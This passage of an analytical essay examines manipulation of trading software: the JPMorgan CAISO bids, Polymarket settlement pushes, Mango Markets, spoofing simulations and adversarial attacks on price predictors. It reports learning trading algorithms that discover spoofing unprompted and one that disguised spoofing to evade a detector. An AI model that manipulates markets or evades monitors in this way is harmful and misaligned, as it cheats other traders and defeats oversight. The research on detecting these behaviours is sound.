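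Other owners also profited from the faulty formula. In June 2013 FERC let CAISO recover $52 million in overpayments to generators, about $35 million of which had gone to JPMorgan. An owner who bids normally and receives too much has done nothing wrong, so FERC's case has to rest on JPMorgan's purpose. The evidence of that purpose is strong. In an internal presentation in January 2011, JPMorgan praised a new strategy that captured make-whole revenue. When CAISO's monitors asked about the bids in March and April, JPMorgan's representatives said they wanted the software to select their units and to respond to the real-time market, but did not mention make-whole payments.

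The bids are harder to call false, because JPMorgan would have had to honour them and the software did not rely on any belief about why JPMorgan had made them. "Exploitation" seems more accurate than "deception" for most of the twelve strategies, apart from the invented 20-hour running time. But the defence that persuaded Norway's Supreme Court fits this case poorly. That defence was that a firm which chooses an imperfect program should accept some losses from it. Here, CAISO chose the formula, but the losses fell on electricity customers, who could not fix it or take their business elsewhere.

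## Trades made to move a price that other software reads

JPMorgan sent its bids directly to the software it wanted to influence. A trader can also influence a program by buying or selling in one market to move a price that the program uses in another. Someone apparently did this on Saturday 17 January 2026 to win a bet on XRP, a cryptocurrency.

### A $1 million purchase two minutes before the close

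The bet took place on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. An "up" contract paid out if XRP did not fall between 12:45 and 1:00 p.m. New York time. Several bots, which solo developers had set up, were acting as market makers in these contracts. The crypto news site Cryptopolitan gives the sequence in *Polymarket trader nets $233K on XRP’s 5% dip*:

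1. A trader with the username @a4385 bought up contracts until they cost about 70 cents, although XRP had fallen by about 0.3% since 12:45.
2. The bots kept selling. The trader ended up with about 77,000 contracts at an average price of 48 cents.
3. Two minutes before the close, a wallet linked to the trader bought $1 million of XRP on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. XRP rose by about 0.5%, which would have put it roughly 0.2% above its starting price.
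4. The contracts paid $1 each. The trader sold the XRP, and its price fell again.

McCarthy explains in *Prediction Markets Face a Pricing Infrastructure Problem* that the bots treated the 70-cent price as a mistake because XRP was down. This was reasonable, since if nobody in the market can affect XRP's price, a contract that needs a 0.3% rise within five minutes is worth well under 70 cents, and a market maker should sell at that price. But the bots did not account for the buyer's ability to change the result. The higher XRP price was an induced value, because XRP actually traded at that price.

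The XRP purchase reportedly cost $6,200, mostly because the trader bought at rising prices and sold at falling ones. Since 77,000 winning contracts pay $77,000, the purchase was worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning by more than about 8 percentage points.

The reported profit of $233,000 cannot all have come from this bet. A gain of 52 cents on each of 77,000 contracts is about $40,000, or $34,000 after the cost of pushing the price. Cryptopolitan attributes the whole sum to the one contract, but CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity* adds that the trader repeated the method in several thinly traded weekend markets. Six or seven wins of this size would add up to the total.

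Both reports rely on posts by a pseudonymous Polymarket trader, PredictTrader, and an account named PolymarketHistory. Neither explains how anyone linked the Binance purchase to @a4385, and McCarthy says only that the trader "allegedly" manipulated the market. CoinMarketCap also says the buying happened late on Saturday night, hours after the contract it describes had ended. The sequence is plausible, but the $233,000 is best read as an unconfirmed total for several bets. PredictTrader wrote that some developers shut their bots down in time and that one lost a year of profits.

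McCarthy, whose employer Kaiko sells price benchmarks, blames the use of a single exchange's price to decide such bets. He is probably wrong about the XRP contract, because another 15-minute XRP contract two days later used a price from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. Struct, a site that lists Polymarket contracts, shows that later contract's rules. Trades that move the price on Binance can still move a combined price, because traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges quickly spread the change to the others.

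### Sixteen thousand five-minute bets on Bitcoin

A single incident known from social media posts is weak evidence. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looks for the same behaviour in a contract that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. The contract pays out if Bitcoin's price does not fall over a five-minute round, and rounds run back to back, day and night. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate every wallet's profit. Their main sample covers the first eight weeks, with 16,073 rounds, 243,155 wallets and more than 60 million trade records.

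They compared these records with Bitcoin trading on Binance from July 2025 onward. The bets settle on Chainlink's combined price, but Binance's price was usually within about 0.025% of it and would have given the same winner in about 85% of rounds.

In a typical round, people traded about 105,000 of these $1 contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance. Although the Bitcoin market was much larger, a trader could decide a close round by pushing the price slightly in the last few seconds, because it typically changed by only 0.066% in five minutes.

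Dai and colleagues divided each round into thirty ten-second periods and measured the order flow in each, which is the difference between the value of Bitcoin that traders bought and the value they sold, counting only orders that executed immediately. After the launch, order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher than before. In the ten seconds after a round ended, Bitcoin's price also reversed about a tenth of its move from the last ten seconds of the round, which it had not done before the launch. Trades based on real news about Bitcoin should move its price for longer.

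A change since the launch could have other causes, so the researchers also compared rounds with one another. In about 6% of rounds, the up contract cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so a small push to the price could still decide the bet. The late rise in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these rounds as in the others. About a quarter of the price move reversed, and the rest presumably did not because the last ten seconds also include plenty of ordinary trading.

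To pick out the rounds most likely to contain a push, they calculated

$$\text{push intensity} = \frac{\text{order flow in the last ten seconds}}{\text{median order flow in the first 25 periods}}$$

ignoring whether the flow was buying or selling. The median round scored about 0.9. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 rounds with scores of at least 16.11, as manipulated. The score uses neither the contract's price nor its result, so a surprising result cannot by itself get a round into this group.

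In the close rounds, the underdog won 65% of the time after a late burst of trading against the slight favourite, compared with 41% in rounds without a large burst. The difference was larger in rounds where the market gave one side at least a 90% chance with ten seconds left. That side normally lost 1% of the time, but when a burst went against it, it lost 34% of the time, or about 104 times in 304 rounds.

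These figures show that late bursts decided many bets, but they are weaker evidence of why people traded, because a large sale of Bitcoin pushes the price down whatever the seller's reasons. The label is also crude, since it would mark a top tenth of rounds even if nobody had manipulated anything. After Polymarket changed its rules in August, 6.2% of rounds still scored above 16.11, so perhaps more than half of the labelled rounds contained only ordinary bursts.

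### Who gained and who lost

| Group | Wallets | Result in labelled rounds | Result in other rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$8.22 million | +$0.09 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.62 million | +$3.11 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.61 million | −$3.20 million |

Dai and colleagues classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five labelled rounds and made at least $2,000 in them, so the group's profit in those rounds is partly a result of how the wallets were selected. These wallets roughly broke even in the other rounds. That result is more informative, because traders who were simply good at predicting Bitcoin should have made money in those rounds too.

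The blockchain records don't connect any wallet to a purchase on Binance, so some of the 821 may have noticed the pushes and bet alongside whoever made them. The $8.2 million is also before Polymarket's fees and whatever the pushes cost on Binance, so the manipulators' real profit was smaller.

Retail traders lost about twelve times as much as market makers, whereas the known victims in the XRP incident were bots. As close rounds neared their end, Polymarket's market makers offered about 64% less at prices near the middle of the market than they otherwise would have. They had apparently learned that selling a contract to someone who is about to make it win is expensive. Market makers on Binance offered about 19% more, which makes sense because selling Bitcoin to someone who has no information about its value is fairly safe.

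The small loss for market makers depends partly on how the researchers defined them. A wallet counted as a market maker only if it traded often, mostly waited for others to accept its offers, and typically ended a round holding similar amounts of each side. A badly designed bot that kept getting stuck with one side, as the XRP bots did, would fall under "retail and other".

In the researchers' theoretical model, the expectation of manipulation can hurt ordinary bettors even in rounds that nobody manipulates. When Bitcoin market makers see that someone has bought an up contract, they treat any late purchase of Bitcoin as a possible attempt to push up the price, so they raise their prices less in response. Honest buyers of up contracts then win less often than if nobody expected manipulation.

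### Could the late trading be hedging?

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to reject hedging by market makers as the explanation for the late Bitcoin purchases. A market maker that has sold up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, so it may buy Bitcoin to protect itself, and many such purchases near the close could look like an attempt to push the price. First, when one side is nearly certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely changes the contract's value, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge, yet late bursts overturned a third of those rounds. Second, a market maker would normally buy gradually as its exposure grew, but net buying on Binance was close to zero 215 seconds into the round, and about $1.7 million arrived in the last ten seconds.

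The argument about near-certain rounds seems a bit overstated. If price changes follow a bell curve, a contract worth 90 cents is still about 44% as sensitive to Bitcoin's price as one worth 50 cents, though this falls to 7% at 99 cents. The timing is harder to explain as hedging, partly because buying Bitcoin just before the close to hedge up contracts already sold would help those contracts win, at the market maker's expense.

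### What happened when Polymarket averaged the price

The first version of the study appeared on 30 June 2026, and a month later Polymarket announced that it would stop deciding these bets on the price at a single moment. From 7 August it used the average price over 30 seconds, and from 14 August the average over 60 seconds. The starting price became an average too.

If a push raises the price by *d* for the last *t* seconds of an averaging window that lasts *T* seconds, the average rises by

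$$d \times \frac{t}{T}$$

A ten-second push therefore counts for one sixth of what it did before. To raise the final figure by 0.05%, a manipulator would have to raise Bitcoin's price by 0.3% for ten seconds, or by 0.05% for the whole minute while other people sold at the higher price.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average. The table shows how often the underdog won, with and without a late burst in its favour.

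| Favourite's chance near the close | Before: burst | Before: no large burst | After: burst | After: no large burst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Under the new rule, a late burst no longer helped the underdog. In the closest rounds, the underdog did considerably worse than usual after one, and it isn't clear why. (The researchers measured the favourite's chance ten seconds before the close under the old rule and sixty seconds before it under the new one, so the two halves are not perfectly comparable.)

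The manipulators' profits almost disappeared. The 921 wallets that met the same classification in the earlier period had made $7.4 million in labelled rounds. In the later period they made a total of $8,000 in such rounds, although 323 of them were still trading. Some decline was likely anyway, because the classification selects wallets that have just done well, and some of those may have been lucky. Press coverage in July may also have deterred some traders. But a fall of 99.9% is far more than either effect would normally produce.

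The change also provides some evidence about motive. Before it, the late rise in order flow was more than three times as large in close rounds as in the others, but afterwards the researchers detected no difference. A new formula for a Polymarket bet would not have given people buying Bitcoin for ordinary reasons a motive to change their timing, though it might have given hedgers one, since five-sixths of the average is already fixed when the last ten seconds begin. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had started spreading their trades over the full minute instead.

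### The cost of averaging

An average lags behind the current price. If the price rises steadily, a 60-second average equals the price 30 seconds ago. The average can also give the wrong direction at the close. Suppose Bitcoin is 0.03% above its starting price for 50 seconds, then falls on real news to 0.09% below it for the last ten. The average is still 0.01% above the starting price, so the up contracts pay out even though Bitcoin ended lower.

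The delay caused by averaging a price probably matters little for a bet, because both sides know the formula in advance and neither needs the latest price for anything else. It matters more for a program that has to act on the current price. A market maker that set its quotes from a one-minute average would keep selling too cheaply after every sudden rise, and anyone watching the live price could profit by buying from it. A longer averaging window makes manipulation more expensive but also lengthens the delay.

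Averaging also works only against pushes that are short compared with the window. The XRP purchase came two minutes before the close. If the price stayed up until the bet ended, as the reports suggest, a 60-second average would have included the full effect. Averaging suits Bitcoin because so many people trade it that holding its price away from the normal level for a minute is expensive. It might protect XRP much less on a weekend.

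Polymarket could instead make the rounds longer. In Dai and colleagues' model, each order before the close comes from an informed trader with probability *π*, and otherwise is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. A final push can change the result only if the earlier orders have left the price close to the dividing line. For an even number of orders *n*, this means that purchases and sales exactly cancel out, which happens with probability

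$$\binom{n}{n/2}\left(\frac{1-\pi^2}{4}\right)^{n/2}$$

If a fifth of orders come from informed traders, the probability is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 1% after a hundred, so a push can decide the outcome less often in longer rounds.

The data fit this prediction. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract raised order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, and no reversal followed. But the XRP contract also lasted fifteen minutes, and a longer round offers less protection when $1 million can move the price by 0.5%, which is several times Bitcoin's typical change over five minutes.

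Exchanges have other defenses. Nasdaq's contracts on its Nasdaq-100 share index use the price from the exchange's closing auction, which combines many people's orders into one price. Dai and colleagues also suggest choosing the closing moment at random, or limiting how many contracts one person may hold. A holding limit directly reduces the profit from pushing the price, although someone with several wallets could get around it.

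### Borrowing against an inflated token

Raising a token's price can also let its holder borrow more. Mango Markets was a crypto platform whose software let customers borrow against their holdings there without human review. In 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used large trades to raise the price of the platform's token, MNGO, by more than 1,000% in 20 minutes, according to Boorghani's *Judge Overturns Convictions in Mango Markets Exploiter’s Crypto Fraud Case*. The software then counted his MNGO position as valuable collateral and let him borrow and withdraw $110 million in other cryptocurrencies.

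A rise of 1,000% multiplies a price by eleven, so a position worth $10 million at the old price would count as $110 million. Eisenberg only needed the software to accept the new price long enough to make the loan, since he could then leave the collateral behind. He didn't need to find a buyer at that price, which would have been difficult once his own purchases stopped. The bots on Polymarket at least received money for the contracts they sold, whereas Mango lent assets against collateral that was about to lose most of its value.

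A 60-second average would not have prevented this. If the price climbed steadily from 1 to 11 over the 20 minutes, the average at the end would have been 10.75. Even a one-hour average would have reached about 2.7, and it would have made the software dangerously slow to respond to a real collapse in the value of a borrower's collateral. A low limit on total lending against MNGO would probably have been more useful, because it would have capped the loss however high the price went.

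Eisenberg went on trial in April 2024. According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*, his lawyers called the scheme a "successful, legal trading strategy" that the platform had allowed, while prosecutors argued that he knew he was committing crimes. The jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation, but the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all the convictions in May 2025.

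Part of the ruling concerned where the trial took place, because Eisenberg had made his trades from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had charged him in New York. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to New York that they offered. A firm working for AscendEX, an exchange where Eisenberg had pushed up the price of MNGO, had staff in Manhattan who helped detect the trading. A Mango investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. Subramanian held that neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes. This part of the ruling did not decide whether Eisenberg unlawfully manipulated the price.

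On the wire fraud charge, Subramanian also found that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* notes that Mango had no terms of service, no ban on manipulation and no requirement to repay loans. In the spoofing cases, by contrast, the exchange's rules required every order to be genuine. Without such rules, it is harder to say what Eisenberg falsely implied by borrowing.

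The ruling does not mean that a trader may do whatever a platform's code permits. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Subramanian judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market and did not consider Mango's design relevant to them. The people trading MNGO on AscendEX had not agreed to Mango's lending rules, and many may never have used Mango.

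## Simulated markets and which traders a spoofer harms

In a simulated market, researchers can run the same trading day with and without decoy orders. They also know every trader's response rule, so they can see which rules lose money. Nobody can rerun a real trading day without the manipulator, which is one reason it remains unclear how much Navinder Sarao's decoys contributed to the 2010 crash, and one reason an appeals court used Michael Coscia's profit as a substitute for his victims' losses.

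Early models of spoofing did not include the traders it harms. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents an investor's portfolio as a position on a small grid, where a lack of trading partners blocks one square and spoofing moves the obstacle out of the way. Such a model can help explain when a trader would want to spoof, but it assumes that decoy orders work. Later simulations include other traders, who may or may not react to the decoys.

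### Ten traders who read the order book

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a stock market with three kinds of trader:

- 500 random traders, who place orders at random prices around their own valuation of the share
- 500 value traders, who compare the market price with their own valuation and trade on the difference
- 10 fast traders, who use order-book imbalance to predict the next price move

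Byrd then added a spoofer, which bought shares, placed large decoy bids slightly below the best bid, and waited for the price to rise. It kept moving the decoys so that nobody could fill them, then sold its shares and cancelled the decoys. Byrd ran this market for 1,160 simulated days. On 200 of them, the added trader was honest and placed no decoys. On the rest, it placed decoys of various sizes at various distances from the best price. The imbalance readers lost money to the spoofer, and larger decoys cost them more, up to a limit. The other traders gained.

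A further 100-day comparison shows the size of the effect in the same market, but with a simpler honest trader and a simpler spoofer. The figures are average daily profits per trader.

| Trader | With the honest trader | With the spoofer |
|---|---:|---:|
| The added trader | $517 | $48,627 |
| Fastest imbalance reader | $1,985 | −$14,827 |
| Each of the other nine imbalance readers | −$1,654 | −$158,853 |
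| Each value trader | −$30 | $531 |
| Each random trader | $55 | $2,261 |

The gains and losses, multiplied by the number of traders in each row, cancel almost exactly, as they should when traders only pass money to one another. The ten imbalance readers together lost about $1.44 million a day. The spoofer got 3% of that, and the other 97% went to a thousand traders who did not cause the losses but happened to be selling when the imbalance readers paid too much, or buying when the readers sold too cheaply.

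Byrd suggests that the random and value traders gained because the imbalance readers could no longer exploit them. This doesn't fit the table very well, because with the honest trader present, the imbalance readers as a group were already losing about $13,000 a day, and only the fastest of them made a profit. It seems more likely that the decoys led the imbalance readers into bad trades with everyone else.

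### What the order book is worth to traders

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) lets traders choose whether to use the order book at all, whereas Byrd's traders who read the imbalance had to keep the same rule however much they lost. Wang and Wellman introduced the model in a 2017 conference paper with the same main title. The 2021 version replaces that paper and two later ones, and adds tests of possible defences.

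The simulated markets have 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each with a rough private estimate of what the security will be worth at the end. Some are random traders, who subtract a random profit margin from their own valuation when they bid. Others, whom this section will call book readers, also keep a record of which recent orders traded and which did not. From this record, a book reader estimates the chance *f*(*P*) that a bid at price *P* will trade. If it values the security at *v*, it chooses the price that maximizes

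$$(v - P) \times f(P)$$

For example, suppose *v* is 110. A bid of 100 with a 60% chance of trading is worth 6.0, and a bid of 102 with a 70% chance is worth 5.6, so the book reader bids 100. A spoofer then places a large bid at 101, and nobody sells to it. The book reader counts this as evidence that bids of 101 or less tend to fail. If its estimated chance of trading at 100 drops to 40%, a bid of 100 is worth 4.0, and the book reader bids 102 instead. Sellers who read the book, by contrast, count the decoy as a sign of willing buyers and ask for higher prices.

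The spoofer keeps a decoy bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid, in an order book that otherwise holds an average of 12 or 30 units on each side. It reacts instantly to every change, so the decoy never trades.

Wang and colleagues first held everyone's strategy fixed and ran 20,000 pairs of markets for each setting. Within a pair, the traders arrived at the same times with the same information, and only the decoys differed. The decoys raised prices in every type of market that contained book readers. The rise was larger with 28 traders than with 65. Where most traders were book readers, it tended to grow over time, because each one took the others' higher bids as confirmation. It faded towards the end as traders' own estimates improved.

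In the 28-trader markets, the book readers lost a combined 184 (in the model's price units) and the random traders gained 19. In the 65-trader markets, the book readers lost 238 and the random traders gained 40. The losses exceeded the gains because traders in these markets have different reasons to hold the security, so a trade can benefit both sides, and distorted prices prevent some of those trades. The net loss was about 0.9% of all gains from trade in the smaller markets and 0.5% in the larger ones. Byrd's figures cover only money changing hands, so they could not show this kind of loss.

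The decoys added little to the spoofer's own profit. In a separate test, a trader who bought one unit cheaply and later sold it earned an average of 201.8 without decoys and 206.1 with them in the 28-trader markets, and 46.3 without and 50.5 with them in the 65-trader markets. If real markets are similar, a spoofer's profit is a poor measure of the harm, and Coscia's $1.4 million may well understate what the other firms lost.

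Wang and colleagues then let the traders choose among seven random strategies and four book-reading ones, and looked for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching to another available strategy. The table shows six of the nine types of market with 65 traders. A range means the researchers found more than one equilibrium.

| Volatility | Traders' own information | Book readers, no spoofer | Book readers, spoofer | Total gains, no spoofer | Total gains, spoofer |
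|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | Good | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Low | Poor | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |
| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| High | Good | 37% | 0–29% | 42,455 | 39,502–41,815 |
| High | Medium | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |
| High | Poor | 89% | 71% | 42,981 | 43,143 |

Spoofing usually led fewer traders to read the order book, but in most markets some still did. Although these traders were sometimes misled, they did better than they would have by ignoring the book.

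The medium case roughly measures both sides of this trade-off. When Wang and colleagues removed the book-reading strategies, total gains were 39,622. Allowing traders to read the book raised total gains by about 3,100, and spoofing then reduced them by 120 to 180. Total gains were therefore much higher when traders could read the book, even with a spoofer manipulating it, than when they could not.

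The largest losses came in the volatile markets where traders had good or medium information. In the one with medium information, every trader stopped reading the order book once the spoofer arrived. Total gains there fell by about 5%, nearly to the 40,458 that traders reached when they had no book-reading strategies. This loss came from traders giving up the information in the book, since the decoys could no longer mislead them. Part of the drop may reflect which equilibria the researchers found, because some of these markets have several equilibria with very different total gains.

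Spoofing slightly raised the average total in two 65-trader markets where traders' own information was poor. In both, traders as a group did a little better when nobody could read the order book, though each preferred to read it. Spoofing may therefore have helped the rest by driving some traders away from the book, but the differences are small.

### Hiding the best prices

An exchange could also make decoys less effective by hiding part of the order book. Wang and colleagues tested "cloaking", in which the exchange hides a set number of the best price levels on both sides. If it hides one level, the highest bid traders can see is really the second highest. A decoy has to be visible to mislead anyone, so the spoofer must place it further from the current price, where it has less effect. The spoofer also can't see how many orders are between its decoy and the next seller.

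The simulations had 64 ordinary traders and one trader who could choose whether to spoof. The table shows how likely this trader is to spoof in equilibrium and how much the other traders gain in total. Each gain is the midpoint of an estimate with an uncertainty of about ±100 to ±170.

| Market | Levels hidden | Chance of spoofing | Other traders' gains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low volatility, poor information | 0 | 100% | 41,793 |
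| | 1 | 0% | 41,948 |
| | 4 | 0–8% | 41,664–41,672 |
| Medium volatility and information | 0 | 100% | 41,753–41,777 |
| | 1 | 0–71% | 41,890–42,033 |
| | 4 | 0–62% | 38,917–41,769 |
| High volatility, good information | 0 | 100% | 41,710 |
| | 1 | 0–100% | 41,192–41,593 |
| | 4 | 0% | 39,680 |

Hiding one level of the order book helped by 0.3% to 0.7% in the first two markets, barely more than the uncertainty in the estimates. It did harm in the volatile market, because a hidden order was often out of date by the time it became visible. Hiding four levels in that market stopped the spoofing, but only because nobody used the book any more, and the other traders lost about 5%.

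A spoofer might try to get around cloaking by placing small bids to locate the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues found that this probing took several attempts at each step of the simulation. Some test bids also traded, which left the spoofer with unwanted units. The effort and risk generally outweighed the gain.

Traders can apply a more selective version of the same idea themselves. Book readers who ignored the best bid and offer lost a lot of useful information, but those who ignored only the second or third price level did nearly as well as before. The spoofer usually placed its decoys at the second level, and when book readers ignored that level, the decoys' effect on prices almost vanished. In one equilibrium of the medium market, every trader ignored the second level, and they made about as much with the spoofer present as ordinary book readers did without it. The spoofer could respond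 by moving its decoys to another level, but it earned less from decoys further from the best bid.

This works because the traders give up only the part of the signal that is easiest to fake and least useful to them. They also need to know roughly where the decoys will be.

### Algorithms that learn to manipulate

Byrd also replaced the scripted spoofer with an algorithm trained only to make a profit. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every attempt. Its only inputs were true/false conditions, such as whether it held shares and whether it could sell them at its target profit. It could buy or sell at the current price, place a bid slightly below the market, cancel or refresh its bids, or do nothing.

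Nobody told the algorithm to spoof. A restricted version, which could only buy, sell or wait, made $405 a day. The full version, which could also place and cancel bids, made between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on how large a bid Byrd allowed, and it behaved much like the scripted spoofer. Its profit peaked with bids of 1,500 shares. Larger bids cost the traders who read the imbalance still more but earned the algorithm less, and on rare days it lost heavily, probably because another trader sold to its decoy bids.

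It is unclear whether such an algorithm is legal, because the American ban depends on intent, and Byrd notes that the CFTC's guidance excludes merely reckless conduct. A firm that asked its algorithm only for profit may therefore not have broken the ban.

Byrd then trained a detector on the scripted spoofer's orders and used it to make the algorithm less likely to choose actions resembling spoofing. The algorithm's average detector score fell from 0.755 to about 0.04, and it still made $21,871 a day. Byrd concludes that it stayed profitable without learning to spoof. But nine of the imbalance readers still lost about $84,000 a day each, roughly 50 times what they lost with the honest trader, so the algorithm had probably found a milder manipulation that the detector did not detect. The detector also needs data on which orders come from the same trader, so the other traders could not use it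 to protect themselves.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes a model that learned to disguise its spoofing as market making. When researchers trained it against a detector that was also learning, it eventually switched to genuine market making.

In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) derive theoretical results that apply to any learning algorithm. A market maker that holds too many shares can sell immediately at the lower price or wait for someone to accept its offer at the higher one. If it also places a bid, demand in the order book appears higher, and a buyer becomes more likely to accept the offer. An algorithm that tracks only its profits can learn this tactic without representing the bid as a decoy. The manipulation comes from the sequence of orders, each of which is harmless by itself. The main risk is that someone sells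 to the bid and leaves the market maker with even more shares, so an algorithm with a higher tolerance for that risk manipulates more often. Cartea and colleagues conclude that conditions on Nasdaq favour this kind of learning. This finding concerns incentives and is not evidence that any particular firm's algorithm has learned to manipulate the market.

Algorithms can also learn to steer other traders with real trades. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators who know something about an asset's value and trade alongside trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Suppose good news raises the value from 100 to 110. The speculators keep buying after the price reaches 110, the trend followers join in, and the price climbs to 120. The speculators then sell, leaving the trend followers with shares worth 110 that they bought for up to 120. Each price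 on the way up is an induced value, as in the Norwegian case.

One speculator may be unable to create a price bubble alone, and a group has trouble cooperating to do it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. And if one defects early, no bubble forms, which leaves the others with little way to punish it. The paper's trading algorithms overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learned to change how they traded after certain price movements, which made defecting unprofitable. This coordination arose when trend following was strong, and it made prices more volatile.

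According to *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), ordinary Q-learning, which only reacts to past results, did not produce these price swings. They arose when algorithms could also plan by anticipating how their current trades would affect later conditions. In a related experiment, simpler algorithms did learn to trade less aggressively on their information, which kept their joint profits high.

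### How realistic are the simulated traders?

The random traders in these models are deliberately crude. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) traces them to a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder, who found that a market's rules can make it efficient even when its traders act randomly, without any intelligence. Random traders are a reasonable stand-in for people who trade for their own reasons and ignore the order book, but real investors of this kind may still read the news or notice a suspicious price.

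The simulated victims are less realistic. A firm whose program lost $158,853 a day would switch it off, and some of Coscia's victims did leave the market. Byrd's dollar figures are therefore best used to identify who loses, not to estimate how much a real firm would lose. The fixed rule is more plausible when the losses are small, since Timber Hill apparently overlooked its robot's mistakes for months. Wang and colleagues' traders can change strategy, but only to another on the researchers' list.

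Their spoofer also has an unrealistic advantage, because its decoys can never trade. Real spoofers risk having their decoys filled, which limits how large the decoys can be and how close to the market. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites market research that found spoof orders deep in the book, whereas the simulated decoys sit just behind the best bid. Coscia's decoys were also close to the market, so practice evidently varies. In the two main simulations, placing decoys further from the market weakened their effect on Wang and colleagues' book readers but made no difference to Byrd's imbalance readers within the range tested. This is probably because the two groups use the book differently. If so, a defence based on the position of the decoys would protect some programs and not others.

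Most of the simulated markets are also small. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* that spoofing was substantially less profitable and harmed other traders less when the order book contained more orders. Coscia still profited from spoofing in busy futures markets by repeating a tiny gain tens of thousands of times.

Goldstein is less worried about realism. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but that being in one does not change how a trading algorithm behaves. This is a good argument about the speculators, since the same algorithm with the same inputs should learn the same things. It hardly applies to the trend followers, because the researchers wrote their behaviour into the model. Real trend followers who lost money on every bubble might stop following trends, and the speculators would then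 have nobody to sell to.

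## Attacks found by optimisation against price predictors and Go programs

Byrd's learning algorithm found its manipulation by trading and repeating whatever made money. An attacker who has a copy of the target program, or can query it often enough, can instead calculate which inputs will mislead it. Researchers published attacks of this kind on stock-price predictors in 2020 and on the strongest public Go program in 2022.

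### How to compute a misleading input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to alter the output as much as possible. Let *f* be the model, *x* the true input, *y* the correct output and *L* a measure of the model's error. The attacker looks for the change *ρ* that solves

$$\max_{\rho}\; L\big(f(x+\rho),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\rho\| \leq \varepsilon$$

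The limit *ε* keeps the change cheap or hard to notice. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead looks for the change that brings the output as close as possible to that answer.

Suppose a model predicts the next price move, in cents, as 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are two market indicators. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, it predicts a rise of 0.4 cents. To push the prediction down, an attacker who can change each indicator by at most 0.1 would lower *a* and raise *b*, because *a* has a positive weight and *b* has a negative one. The prediction becomes 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3, a fall of 0.1 cents. If the attacker picked the two directions at random, only one of the four combinations would turn the predicted rise into a fall.

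The advantage of computed changes over random noise grows with the number of inputs. In a linear model with *n* equally weighted inputs, *n* computed changes of equal size all push the output the same way, so they move it *n* times as far as a single change. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move it only √*n* times as far. With 6,000 inputs, computed changes move the output about 77 times as far as noise of the same size. A model can therefore be robust to noise in market data and still be easy to mislead on purpose.

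### Orders computed to fool a price predictor

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that use order-book data to predict price movements. They used Nasdaq order-book snapshots for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, spaced a hundredth of a second apart. For each snapshot, they averaged the ten best bid prices and ten best offer prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. Each model took one minute of these averages (6,000 numbers) as input and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds.

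The attacker could only add orders, in whole shares, at those twenty prices. The orders would have cost at most $100,000 if they had all traded. Few did, and the average loss to the attacker was under a dollar. For comparison, the researchers also placed random orders worth more than $2 million. The table shows how often one type of neural network still predicted correctly. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

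| Stock | Unaltered data | Random orders | Computed orders | Average capital for computed orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

Nvidia was harder to attack because a share cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer shares traded, so adding even one share was a relatively large change.

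Simple linear models were less accurate than this network on unaltered data, by at most two percentage points, but held up better under attack, at 17% for Ford and 20% for General Electric.

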